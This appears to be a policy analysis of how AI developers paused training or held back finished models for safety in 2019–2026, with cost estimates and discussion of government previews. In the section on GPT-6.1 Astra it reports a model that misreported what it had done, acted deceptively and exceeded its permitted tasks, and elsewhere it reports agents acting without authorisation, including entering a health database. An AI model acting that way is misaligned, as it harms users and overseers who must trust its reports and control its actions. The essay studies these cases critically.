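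METR's review shows the value and limits of such access. Its researchers examined internal data and interviewed staff between 12 August and 29 October, and reached a conclusion about Anthropic's speed that the company might not have welcomed. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. They also left before November, so they could not have seen whether the company avoided using its chips for the new model.

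There is less doubt that OpenAI's pauses happened, because incidents triggered them and the company described the repairs in detail. The doubt is whether the repairs were good enough for training to restart. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

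The company also decides internally whether to proceed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before reaching customers. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

OpenAI has published figures that could make future pauses easier to check, despite their value to competitors. They show how the perplexity of its models, a measure of how well a model predicts text, has changed over time. A long halt in pretraining should eventually show up as slower improvement, but the figures would be much less useful for spotting an 11-day halt in reinforcement learning.

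Neither company has published criteria for ending its pause that outsiders could apply. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a precise list of unfinished security work would help attackers. But a company could give an evaluator the list in advance and let the evaluator announce when the work was done. Without an arrangement like this, outsiders who learn that a pause has ended can't tell whether it achieved its purpose.

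### What the companies were willing to lose

The table compares the pauses as the companies have described them. It lists the longer hold on OpenAI's large training run separately.

| Pause | What stopped | What continued | Length | What ended it | Cost admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some frontier reinforcement learning | Sales of existing models | Two weeks | Better isolation, monitoring and alignment training | Delay to parts of Astra's development and release |
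| OpenAI, large run | Reinforcement learning for future versions of Astra | Smaller-scale training | Until 28 August | Stricter requirements for training systems | As above |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and much internal use of the most capable models | Sales of existing models | 11 days | Security repairs and removal of internet access | "A real competitive cost" |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk training environments | Lower-risk training | Several weeks | Unclear | Unclear |
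| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of the next model | Smaller-scale research and product launches | At least six weeks | Not ended by early December | A "very substantial" delay in a close race |

Both companies have accepted some loss. In May 2024, OpenAI's testers had only one week to examine GPT-4o because the company's leaders had set a launch date. In September 2026, OpenAI halted work on its best models for more than a week, during a month of strong demand. This suggests that it is sometimes willing to give up speed for safety.

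However, three of the four pauses came after incidents, when restarting at once would also have been risky. OpenAI has had to inform more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Another break-in could have brought lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of large customers. Even a company that cared only about money might have paused for 11 days to avoid that, so these pauses are weak evidence of how much OpenAI would give up for safety alone.

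Pausing can also bring benefits that offset the cost. In September, Altman said shifting the focus to safety would be worth the cost because it would maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). Some of that confidence should lead to sales. Anthropic's delay may have a similar benefit, and the company's shares rose on the day of the announcement.

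Anthropic's pretraining delay is the best evidence that a developer is willing to accept commercial losses to pause, because the company says no incident forced it. But Anthropic may have chosen a moment when it had unusually little to lose. The LessWrong commenter RogerDearnaley thought OpenAI had lost about as much time as Anthropic. He also suspected that Chinese developers were falling behind because American companies had made it harder for them to train on the answers of American models. If he is right on both points, Anthropic could wait six weeks and keep most of its lead.

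He also thought it rational for Anthropic to slow down only as long as it didn't fall behind. If AI has an 80% chance of turning out well when Anthropic gets there first and a 60% chance when someone else does, he wrote, dropping out of the race would make the world less safe. A company that reasons this way will accept delays up to the length of its lead and refuse longer ones, however worried it is. The six-week delay was probably too short for Anthropic to lose first place, so it is consistent with both this reasoning and a greater willingness to sacrifice.

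The pauses that executives considered and rejected would be better evidence of their limits, but companies have no reason to announce those. January may provide a harder test. If Anthropic's security work is late and OpenAI and Google are by then training their next models at full speed, extending the delay will do Anthropic more commercial harm than starting it did.

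## Finished models held back from release

Executives who hold back a finished model know more about what they are giving up than executives who pause training, because their staff have already used the model. They are also more tempted to go ahead, since the model could start earning money within days. The recorded cases go back to 2019, when hardly any money was at stake.

### GPT-2 and the first Claude

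In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but published only a much smaller version. The company feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce spam and fake news. Amodei, then OpenAI's research director, insisted that the world needed time to prepare, according to *Mythical monster* (2026). OpenAI published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

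Delaying the full-sized GPT-2 cost OpenAI almost nothing, because it had no products to sell until 2020, but it did lose some of its lead. In August 2019, two researchers from Brown University published their own copy of the model, about three months before OpenAI released the original. GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, but thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, considers the caution reasonable because OpenAI didn't yet know what it had built.

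Anthropic's first hold may have been far more expensive. In 2025, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that his company had delayed the first version of Claude "roughly six months", shortly before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. He said Anthropic wasn't sure how safe the new technology was and didn't want to start a race. In his view, the choice had "real commercial consequences", according to the transcript of CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. On Nikhil Kamath's podcast, he said one consequence was that Anthropic lost the lead in consumer AI, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*.

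Claude launched in March 2023, as NDTV noted in its report on the podcast. Anthropic could have launched it six months earlier, in about September 2022, two or three months before ChatGPT. That fits Amodei's estimate that the world "gained a few months". By this count, more than half of the delay came after ChatGPT's launch, when Anthropic could no longer prevent a race by waiting. The company spent part of that time testing Claude with a few partner businesses.

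ChatGPT's early start has been worth a great deal to OpenAI, but Anthropic would have been unlikely to win that market just by launching first. Anthropic didn't open its own chat website to the public until July 2023, four months after Claude's launch, so it was probably not ready to serve millions of people in 2022.

The hold may not have slowed OpenAI either. The Atlantic reported in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had hurried to launch ChatGPT partly because they had heard that Anthropic was building a chatbot. Companies have a reason to speed up if they know a rival has a model but don't know the rival is deliberately holding it back.

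### A late warning about Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In mid-February 2025, days before the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, senior members of Anthropic's safety team sent Amodei a Slack message, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Racks Up Billions in Sales as ‘Ethical’ AI Alternative* (2025). They were worried that the model could help people create biological weapons if it didn't have the right safeguards.

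The worry came from a controlled trial, which typically compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help. Five members of Anthropic's frontier red team, which looks for dangerous abilities in new models, were at a conference in Santa Clara when they learned the results. They ran back to their hotel room and studied the data for hours but still couldn't tell whether the model was safe, according to Hvylya's retelling of a TIME investigation.

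Under Anthropic's rules at the time, a model at AI Safety Level 2 might give instructions for making a biological weapon, but not reliably or in more detail than an internet search would. A Level 3 model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge make one. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached Level 3, Anthropic would have had to protect the model better against theft and block dangerous answers. If it couldn't do this at once, it would have had to deliberately weaken the model or postpone the launch.

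Amodei ordered more tests, although rivals were rushing to release their own models and he was closing a funding round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. After nearly a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei called the decision to delay "painful" because of market pressure, according to Infobae, an Argentine outlet summarising Bloomberg's reporting in Spanish. Hvylya puts the delay at 10 days. The two accounts are compatible, since Anthropic may have needed a few more days after the tests to prepare the launch.

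The delay cost very little in sales. Anthropic's projected annual revenue was $2 billion in April 2025, twice what it had been four months earlier, so it was probably around $1.4 billion in February. If the new model was going to raise revenue by 10%, a 10-day delay cost about $4 million, at a time when the company was raising $3.5 billion.

Amodei therefore had more reason to worry about his investors and rivals than about sales, but the delay does not seem to have caused him problems with either. Anthropic launched the model on 24 February, and the Wall Street Journal reported the same day that the company was finalising the funding round, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Debuts Different Levels of Reasoning for Claude, Announces $3.5 Billion Fundraise*. Elon Musk's xAI had released Grok 3 a week earlier, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet still came out three days before OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

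A bad result would have tested Anthropic much harder, because it did not launch a model with Level 3 protections until May 2025. It might have had to choose between holding Claude 3.7 Sonnet for three months and selling a weakened version. The warning also came late in development. Anthropic explained in the model's system card that it runs a suite of safety evaluations once its models are fully trained, which leaves little time to deal with a surprise before launch.

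Still, the case is good evidence that a late safety concern can move a launch date. Anthropic delayed the launch while its testers were unsure. Nine months earlier, OpenAI's testers had squeezed their work on GPT-4o into the week before a fixed launch date.

### Claude Mythos

Anthropic held Claude Mythos back for months. Staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026, and the public first learned of the model from a leak, which thezvi described that spring in *AI #162*. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not release Mythos to the public yet because the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. About 50 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, got access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their own systems first.

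The danger of releasing Mythos was more specific than it had been with GPT-2. thezvi wrote that if anyone with a credit card could have used Mythos, attackers would have gained a supply of previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser.

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that Anthropic made a Mythos-class model generally available on 9 June. Customers got Fable 5, which had strict safeguards, while a less restricted version, Mythos 5, went first to a small group of partners working on cyber defence and infrastructure.

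On 21 October, Amodei replied in a long post on X to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had questioned whether Anthropic still put safety first. Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially, including the four-month wait for Mythos. He wrote of that delay, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," as quoted in *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026).

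Some of the coverage overstated this claim. Amodei said only that Anthropic had "likely" given up part of a lead, of unstated length. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026) at one point described this as a full four-month lead that Anthropic had deliberately given up. The same article correctly noted that he gave no figure for lost revenue.

Safety concerns probably delayed the model's release by between nine and 15 weeks, so even four months is an overestimate. The public release came 15 weeks after the first internal use, but Anthropic would have needed some of that time for ordinary testing and launch preparations. It came nine weeks after the announcement.

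People also disagree about how big a lead Anthropic had to lose. The writer Ramez Naam compared Mythos with other companies' models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and found Mythos only narrowly ahead of OpenAI's. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt questioned whether that analysis meant much. In *Claude Mythos #3*, thezvi thought the comparison was meaningful but pointed out that Claude models tend to score lower on the index than their overall ability would suggest, so Mythos may have been further ahead than its score implied.

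The lead had not disappeared by June. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, was still on hold in early July during talks with the government. Amodei's "significant chunk" is therefore plausible, but nobody outside Anthropic can confirm it, and he made the claim while defending the company's record.

Anthropic took in about $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $89 million a day. If Mythos would have added 10% to that, holding it back for nine to 15 weeks cost roughly $560 million to $940 million in sales. The true figure may be lower because Anthropic still gave customers a new model in mid-April, Claude Opus 4.7, which thezvi's *AI #164* called presumably the most advanced model the public could use.

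Anthropic may also have lacked the chips to serve Mythos widely. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* asked whether talk of danger was a cover story for a shortage of computing power. *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Anthropic and its competitors were tightening customers' usage limits in the spring, which fits that suspicion. But a shortage alone would not explain why the company gave early access to organisations that maintain widely used software, or why it put stronger cyber safeguards in place before the general release. A shortage would have made it cheaper to hold the model back for safety, but would not have been the reason for doing so.

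Anthropic's valuation rose while it held the model back. In *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, Nolan (2026) put the company's value at around $380 billion in April and suggested that its unusual stance could benefit it in the long run. By early June, before the public could use any Mythos-class model, Anthropic had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Fast-growing revenue presumably explains most of that rise, but announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell also signals to investors how powerful it is.

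The hold gave defenders time. Amodei wrote that many companies had used the four months to strengthen their security before models with similar skills became common. In October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. If that is right, the organisations in Project Glasswing had access to Mythos for about six months before they faced a comparable Chinese model.

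### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI made a similar decision about GPT-6 Astra on a shorter timescale. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities" in the unfinished model. It paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements and slowed Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards. OpenAI also told the White House it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

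OpenAI had not announced a launch date for Astra, so nobody outside the company can say how long the delay was. The rollout began on 3 September, 27 days after the warning, but some of that time would have gone into finishing the model anyway. If all 27 days were delay, and Astra was going to add 10% to OpenAI's annual revenue run-rate of about $50 billion, the delay cost the company about $370 million in revenue.

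OpenAI reduced the cost by restricting Astra's dangerous features instead of the whole model. Most customers could use Astra for programming and office work, but only a small group of testers had access to its advanced cybersecurity skills. Other security professionals were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

Everyone else had to accept a somewhat less convenient product. OpenAI warned that its monitoring might slow or stop legitimate work, especially during long Astra tasks. In ChatGPT, the user could review the action and continue. Through the API, the task would stop, which is a bigger problem for a business that runs its software overnight with nobody watching. OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" at launch.

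Anthropic accepted a comparable loss with Fable 5. When a question about biology triggers the model's safety filter, a weaker model answers it instead. Many ordinary researchers trigger the filter, and Amodei wrote that rivals use this to win customers from Anthropic. An August update cut the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's own tests, according to 凤凰网, but limits on research with both peaceful and dangerous uses remained.

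Restrictions like these make the service slightly worse for months. Executives find that easier to accept than a delay that stops every sale, but competitors can also exploit it more easily.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, less than four weeks after Astra's launch, OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not met OpenAI's standards for safety and alignment in internal tests.

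OpenAI had designed GPT-6.1 Astra to handle more complex tasks with less human help, and expected to build it into ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the tests revealed two faults. The model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, and in some tests did not accurately report what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back for instructions.

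Making changes the user didn't ask for and failing to report them honestly make each other worse. Suppose a user asks the model to repair one file and it changes five others. The user can undo the changes if the model reports them honestly, but otherwise may find out only when something breaks. A model that works alone for hours can make many such changes before anyone looks.

It is unclear how often GPT-6.1 Astra failed or how far it fell short. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar", which suggests a narrow failure. She also said OpenAI sets an extremely high standard for models it gives to users.

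"For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," Jain said. The new model had improved in some ways, including being less inclined to avoid tasks, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, a Romanian report based on Reuters. That improvement may be related to the faults, since a model that learns to finish its work whatever happens may also learn to work around a missing permission or claim success when it has failed. Jain did not say that this was the cause, but it would explain why the company couldn't keep the improvements and remove the faults.

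OpenAI made the announcement a day before its developer conference in San Francisco, where it had unveiled products for programmers in previous years. In May 2024, by contrast, it had rushed to release GPT-4o a day before Google's conference. A new flagship model would have attracted attention at OpenAI's conference even if customers had to wait until October to use it.

Competition was also strong that week. Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and added Claude Sonnet 5.5 by the end of the month, so customers comparing the two companies saw that Anthropic had released two new models while its competitor had cancelled one.

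OpenAI still had a new model to offer, the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol, which its subscribers could use by 11 October. But they got much less for their money than Anthropic's subscribers did. In tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis, described by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a $200 monthly plan bought about five times as much use of Opus 5.5 as of GPT-6.1 Sol, measured at API prices. Sol could keep some customers from leaving, but it competed poorly with a rival's best model.

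The decision was less costly than it looked. OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, was only 25 days old and still competitive. OpenAI was also so short of chips that it was still refusing new customers for its $200 plan, and a second demanding model would have competed for the same capacity. Some training and evaluation of its strongest models was paused that week, so OpenAI might have had trouble getting GPT-6.1 Astra ready for October anyway.

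Releasing the model could also have been expensive. OpenAI was reviewing a series of incidents in which its models had acted without permission, including an experimental model getting into an Australian health system's database. Customers would quickly notice an agent that exceeded its instructions, so a company concerned only with revenue might have made the same decision, as it might have with the September training pause.

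OpenAI gave no new release date for the model, so the cost of holding it back depends on how long OpenAI went without an equally good replacement. If GPT-6.1 Astra was going to raise revenue by 10%, each month without it cost OpenAI about $410 million in revenue. Over a year that would be about $5 billion, or two-fifths of the roughly $12 billion shortfall in OpenAI's run-rate against its internal outlook in November.

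However, people familiar with the matter mostly blamed GPT-6.2 for the autumn's weak sales. The outlook may also have assumed some revenue from the shelved model. If so, part of the shortfall was revenue OpenAI knowingly gave up when it shelved the model.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest recorded case of a company holding back a finished model. OpenAI confirmed the decision, a named executive explained it, and the planned release month and the model's faults are public. Press reports disagreed only about what to call it. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) treated the release as cancelled, while Rai called it shelved. The difference matters when estimating the loss, because a shelved model might still come out, while a cancelled one is valuable only for what its developers learn from it.

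### Delays for other reasons

Companies also hold back models that aren't good enough or that they don't have enough chips to run. These delays are little evidence of how much money a company will give up for safety.

In May 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed Llama 4 Behemoth because engineers were struggling to improve its capabilities enough. Meta never released the model. A chip shortage can also delay access to a model. When OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 in February 2025, Altman said the company had run out of the specialised chips it needed, so subscribers to the $20 plan had to wait about a week longer than those paying $200.

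In September 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). In October, Meta released Muse Wonder, which *Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026) described as Meta's first model to reach the frontier alongside those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It is unclear whether Muse Wonder was the delayed model.

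A company that is catching up can also use a safety delay to improve its model, so the two motives are difficult to separate. Meta also had less to lose than its rivals. Patience observed that Meta has no cloud business or enterprise sales force to sell Muse Wonder, and that it makes no money directly from the model. A month's delay would have reduced its revenue very little, though it would have lost some prestige.

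Google never released Gemini 3.5 Pro. According to United Daily News' *Google unveils most advanced Gemini AI model* (2026), it shelved the model while updating its Flash models and preparing Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September. Google's reasons are unclear. The model may have been too weak, or Gemini 4 may have made it obsolete before it was ready. Without evidence of a failed safety test, it would be a mistake to count Gemini 3.5 Pro as an example of caution.

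Safety is a more convincing explanation for holding back Mythos and GPT-6.1 Astra, because some details of those cases are hard to explain by a weak model or a lack of chips. Outside organisations could already use Mythos and had reason to say so if it was disappointing. OpenAI admitted to embarrassing faults in Astra that it could have passed off as ordinary technical problems. For Muse, outsiders have little evidence beyond Zuckerberg's statement, which he made while suggesting that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

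### How companies afforded to wait

Holding a model back costs a company less if it has something else to sell. The table shows what customers could use in the cases where the company gave safety as its main reason.

| Model | How long customers waited | What the company could sell instead | Who had early access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Nine months | Nothing | Everyone, but only to smaller versions |
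| First Claude | About six months | Nothing | A few partner businesses |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 10 days | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Unclear |
| Claude Mythos | Nine to 15 weeks | Claude Opus 4.6, then Opus 4.7 | About 50 organisations |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unclear | GPT-5.6 Sol | Unclear |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date given | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | Unclear |

Only the first two companies on the list, OpenAI and Anthropic, had no commercial business to protect yet. OpenAI lost nothing by delaying GPT-2. Anthropic may have lost its best chance of a large consumer business by delaying Claude, but in 2022 its executives had no sales figures in which to see that loss.

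Since then, each time a company has held back a finished model, it has had another to offer instead. This worked best with Mythos. Anthropic could hold back its strongest model and still lead the market because Opus 4.7 was new and, at least in thezvi's view, better than anything competitors offered the public. GPT-6.1 Sol helped OpenAI less as a substitute because Anthropic's latest models were already on sale.

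Restricted access also gave Anthropic some of the benefit of a launch without selling Mythos to everyone, because the organisations in Project Glasswing could confirm that the model was real and valuable. OpenAI got no such publicity from GPT-6.1 Astra. Its recent launch of GPT-6 Astra made it commercially easier to hold the newer model back, although that advantage would have shrunk with every new model from a rival.

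These holds show that companies will give up some revenue when they are in a fairly strong position. No company in these cases held back a model for months while its existing products were falling behind and it had nothing else to offer. OpenAI came closest with GPT-6.1 Astra, but its existing flagship was less than a month old. A developer with an ageing flagship and impatient investors would have to give up much more.

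### Delays that nobody announces

Outsiders learned of several of these holds late or by accident. Bloomberg reported the delay to Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months after the model's launch. Mythos became known through a leak, without which Anthropic might have explained itself at a different time. In April, thezvi called Mythos the first model since GPT-2 that its developer had at first kept from the public entirely. The first Claude had also been unavailable to the public for months, but Anthropic didn't announce this at the time.

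A company that has not announced a launch date can postpone the launch without telling anyone. Infobae mentions that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all been late with new versions of their most advanced models by May 2025, but does not give a reason for each delay. Some of the delays may have been for safety. Most were probably for ordinary technical problems, which companies seldom want to publicize.

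The public record could understate or overstate how cautious AI companies are. If companies often delay models by a week or two for extra tests without announcing it, they are more careful than the record suggests. But they are also more likely to publicise a delay when it makes them look responsible, as Amodei did with Mythos, or when a leak or a government inquiry leaves them little choice. A count of announced holds therefore can't show whether companies became more cautious in 2026 or only started announcing more of their delays.

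## Showing a model to officials and the public before release

Once a company previews a model, it can no longer delay the launch unnoticed. Customers, competitors and officials start making plans that depend on the model, and the company may have to explain any delay to them. In late July 2026, Altman previewed GPT-6 Astra in Washington, about five weeks before its launch. Some people suspect that such previews make a model harder to hold back.

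### How a preview can raise the cost of delay

A preview can lead customers to postpone purchases. A firm about to sign a one-year contract may wait for the new model, and a software company may design a product around something only the new model can do. Suppose the invented company from the earlier estimates, which has $60 billion in run-rate revenue, gave a preview, and customers then put off spending equal to 2% of that revenue. The company would lose $3.3 million a day until the launch, so a six-week delay would cost about $830 million instead of $690 million.

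Competitors can respond to a preview by launching their own models sooner or offering discounts to customers who are waiting. Officials may arrange tests of the model or cite it in speeches about national strength. If executives then postpone the launch, they must do so in public, and people may take the delay as a sign that the model is dangerous or doesn't work.

Economists call this kind of early publicity product preannouncement. In *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986), Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner studied technologies that become more useful as more people use them. In their model, customers arrive steadily and choose between an old technology and a better, incompatible one that isn't ready yet. If nobody announces the new technology, everyone who arrives before its launch adopts the old one, which becomes harder to displace. An early announcement persuades some customers to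 wait, and this can decide which technology wins. The announcement can also leave customers worse off overall, because those who already adopted the old technology end up in a shrinking network.

In *Truth or Consequences* (2001), Barry Bayus, Sanjay Jain and Ambar Rao studied "vaporware", software that companies announce long before it is ready. In their model, a company may announce an unrealistically early date to discourage a rival from developing a similar product. They found evidence that some software companies did this deliberately.

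These results apply only partly to AI models. Customers who pay for a model through an API have little reason to wait, because they can use today's model and switch when the new one is released. They also gain little from other firms using the same model. A preview is more likely to delay long contracts or projects that current models can't handle.

A preview is also unlikely to discourage rivals among the largest AI companies, which are already building their next models. It could instead make them hurry, as OpenAI reportedly did in 2022 when it heard that Anthropic was building a chatbot. Neither study considered that a government might see the product early and object to it.

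How much a pause hurts the company also depends on who has seen the model. Officials at a private briefing usually aren't about to buy it, so a delay mainly risks the company's credibility with them. Customers with limited access may start to rely on the model in their work. A public launch event reaches everyone and often comes with a release date, so pausing after one is the most embarrassing.

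### The June executive order

In the United States, showing a new model to the government became a semi-official step in 2026. President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up two things:

- A classified set of tests for measuring how good a model is at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
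- A voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days. The developer and the government can also choose together which "trusted partners" get the model early.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as coming before public release. If those partners then tried the model for two weeks, the public might not get it until 44 days after the government did.

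An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days for the review, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). For the invented company, whose new model would bring in $16 million a day, a delay of 14 days costs $230 million, 30 days $490 million and 90 days $1.5 billion. A review that runs alongside the company's own tests may cost nothing. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days.

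The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or clearance. The day after Trump signed the order, OpenAI said Altman would argue against requiring government approval for new models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026). Reuters noted that federal requirements could hurt the industry's profits if they slowed releases.

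Altman supported government testing and asked Congress to give the Commerce Department more money for it. OpenAI wanted the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to have a larger role and wanted more openness about the results, according to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal. By 29 July he was telling reporters that he supported federal AI legislation, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit* (2026). These positions are compatible, since a law can require a company to test a model without requiring the company to get permission to sell it.

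### The restricted start of GPT-5.6

Before the new framework existed, officials used an early look at a model to slow its release. In June, OpenAI showed the White House what its next model, GPT-5.6, could do. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, then asked the company to release it only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had abilities similar to Anthropic's Mythos.

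OpenAI agreed, and the limited preview began on 26 June. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company gave the government the names of proposed customers, and officials gave feedback. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default". *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports the company's complaint that the arrangement kept its best tools from people who needed them.

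Everyone else got access on 9 July, after government tests and further meetings. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*), but he didn't say what they were, so it is hard to tell whether the review made the model safer. He thought government testing was good as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick", and he expected it to go more smoothly for the next model.

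The 13-day wait probably cost OpenAI less than $150 million. The company took in about $10 billion in the following quarter. If GPT-5.6 was going to add 10% to that, 13 days without it cost about $140 million. But the selected partners could already use the model, and OpenAI had planned two more weeks of human testing before the wider launch anyway, so the cost may have been close to zero.

It is unclear how voluntary the restriction was. A White House official told Mills that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies" and that the government had given no approval because none was necessary. But two weeks before the limited preview, the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 offline, and OpenAI's executives could reasonably have worried about the consequences of refusing. OpenAI said it had accepted the restriction because it was the best way to reach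 more customers within weeks.

Roytburg and Nolan report that Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called the government's approach "a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser who later joined OpenAI, objected that the approach had no consistent rules.

An unpredictable review could also drive away customers. Five Democratic senators warned in a letter dated 3 August (U.S. Senate, 2026) that customers who can't predict whether they will have access to American models "will plan around that uncertainty" and might keep those models out of important work or choose Chinese ones. In *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*, Gioino (2026) reports that Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, agreed that unpredictability made things worse but thought customers chose Chinese models mainly because they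 were cheap and easy to adapt. If he is right, American companies would lose few customers because of a short, predictable review.

### Astra's previews in Washington

OpenAI announced its next round of briefings on 21 July, when its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said that Altman would present a new family of models to the administration and lawmakers the following week (Exame, *OpenAI apresentará novos modelos de IA ao governo Trump*, 2026). A person familiar with the plans told Semafor that Altman would meet Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

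OpenAI says in its newsletter *From Capability to Utility* that Altman, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon and researcher Noam Brown previewed its "newest models" to leading economists and to officials on Capitol Hill, at the White House and elsewhere in the executive branch. They showed how a worker could supervise a team of AI agents on a large assignment. According to the newsletter, audiences were excited about the benefits for science and mathematics, and wanted workers and business owners to benefit too.

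The newsletter doesn't name Astra, the lawmakers who attended or a release date, but Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Astra's capabilities were Altman's main topic in his meetings with the administration and the White House. It is therefore well established that he described Astra to officials, and senators very probably heard about it too. It is less clear which senators did, or whether they watched the model work or only heard a presentation.

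Altman may also have wanted "speedy approval" of the model in return. He planned to push for it, according to an Axios report retold in The Next Web's *What OpenAI will show the White House this week* (2026). The retelling isn't fully reliable, because it says the same model had broken into Hugging Face, and OpenAI later told Axios that Astra was not involved.

The visit was also well timed to influence the review framework, which was due on 1 August. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already suggested changes to a draft. But OpenAI said the purpose was to explain what its models could do, and any wish to speed up the launch or shape the rules is an inference.

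### Pressure or freedom to delay

If the meetings made Astra harder to delay, OpenAI's next actions might reflect that. The table shows the number of days from 29 July, when Altman was meeting lawmakers.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after 29 July |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August | OpenAI credits an internal version of Astra with advances on ten open mathematical problems | 3 |
| 7 August | OpenAI slows Astra's development over its possible hacking abilities | 9 |
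| 1 September | OpenAI says it will release Astra soon | 34 |
| 3 September | The first customers get access | 36 |

The slowdown on 7 August is evidence against strong pressure. OpenAI had just promoted Astra to some of the most powerful people in the country, and to the public through the mathematical results. Nine days after the meetings, it said the model might be too dangerous to continue with as planned.

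But slowing down was fairly easy in this case. OpenAI had announced no launch date, so it broke no public promise. Its safety framework required the slowdown, which gave executives an explanation officials could respect. The company also made clear that it would release Astra eventually, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Officials' expectations didn't prevent the delay, but they could still have shortened it.

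The 3 September launch is equally ambiguous. OpenAI may have hurried to satisfy people who had seen the preview, or its safeguards may have been ready. The government's review could also have affected the date. The administration announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework, and a full 30-day review starting that day would have ended on 2 September, the day before the launch. The start date and length of Astra's review are unclear, so the timing may be a coincidence.

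The launch plan could also have prompted the preview. Companies tend to preview models they already expect to launch soon, so a launch five weeks later would be unsurprising even if the preview had no effect on it. If Altman did go to Washington to seek speedy approval, the launch plan was a reason for the preview.

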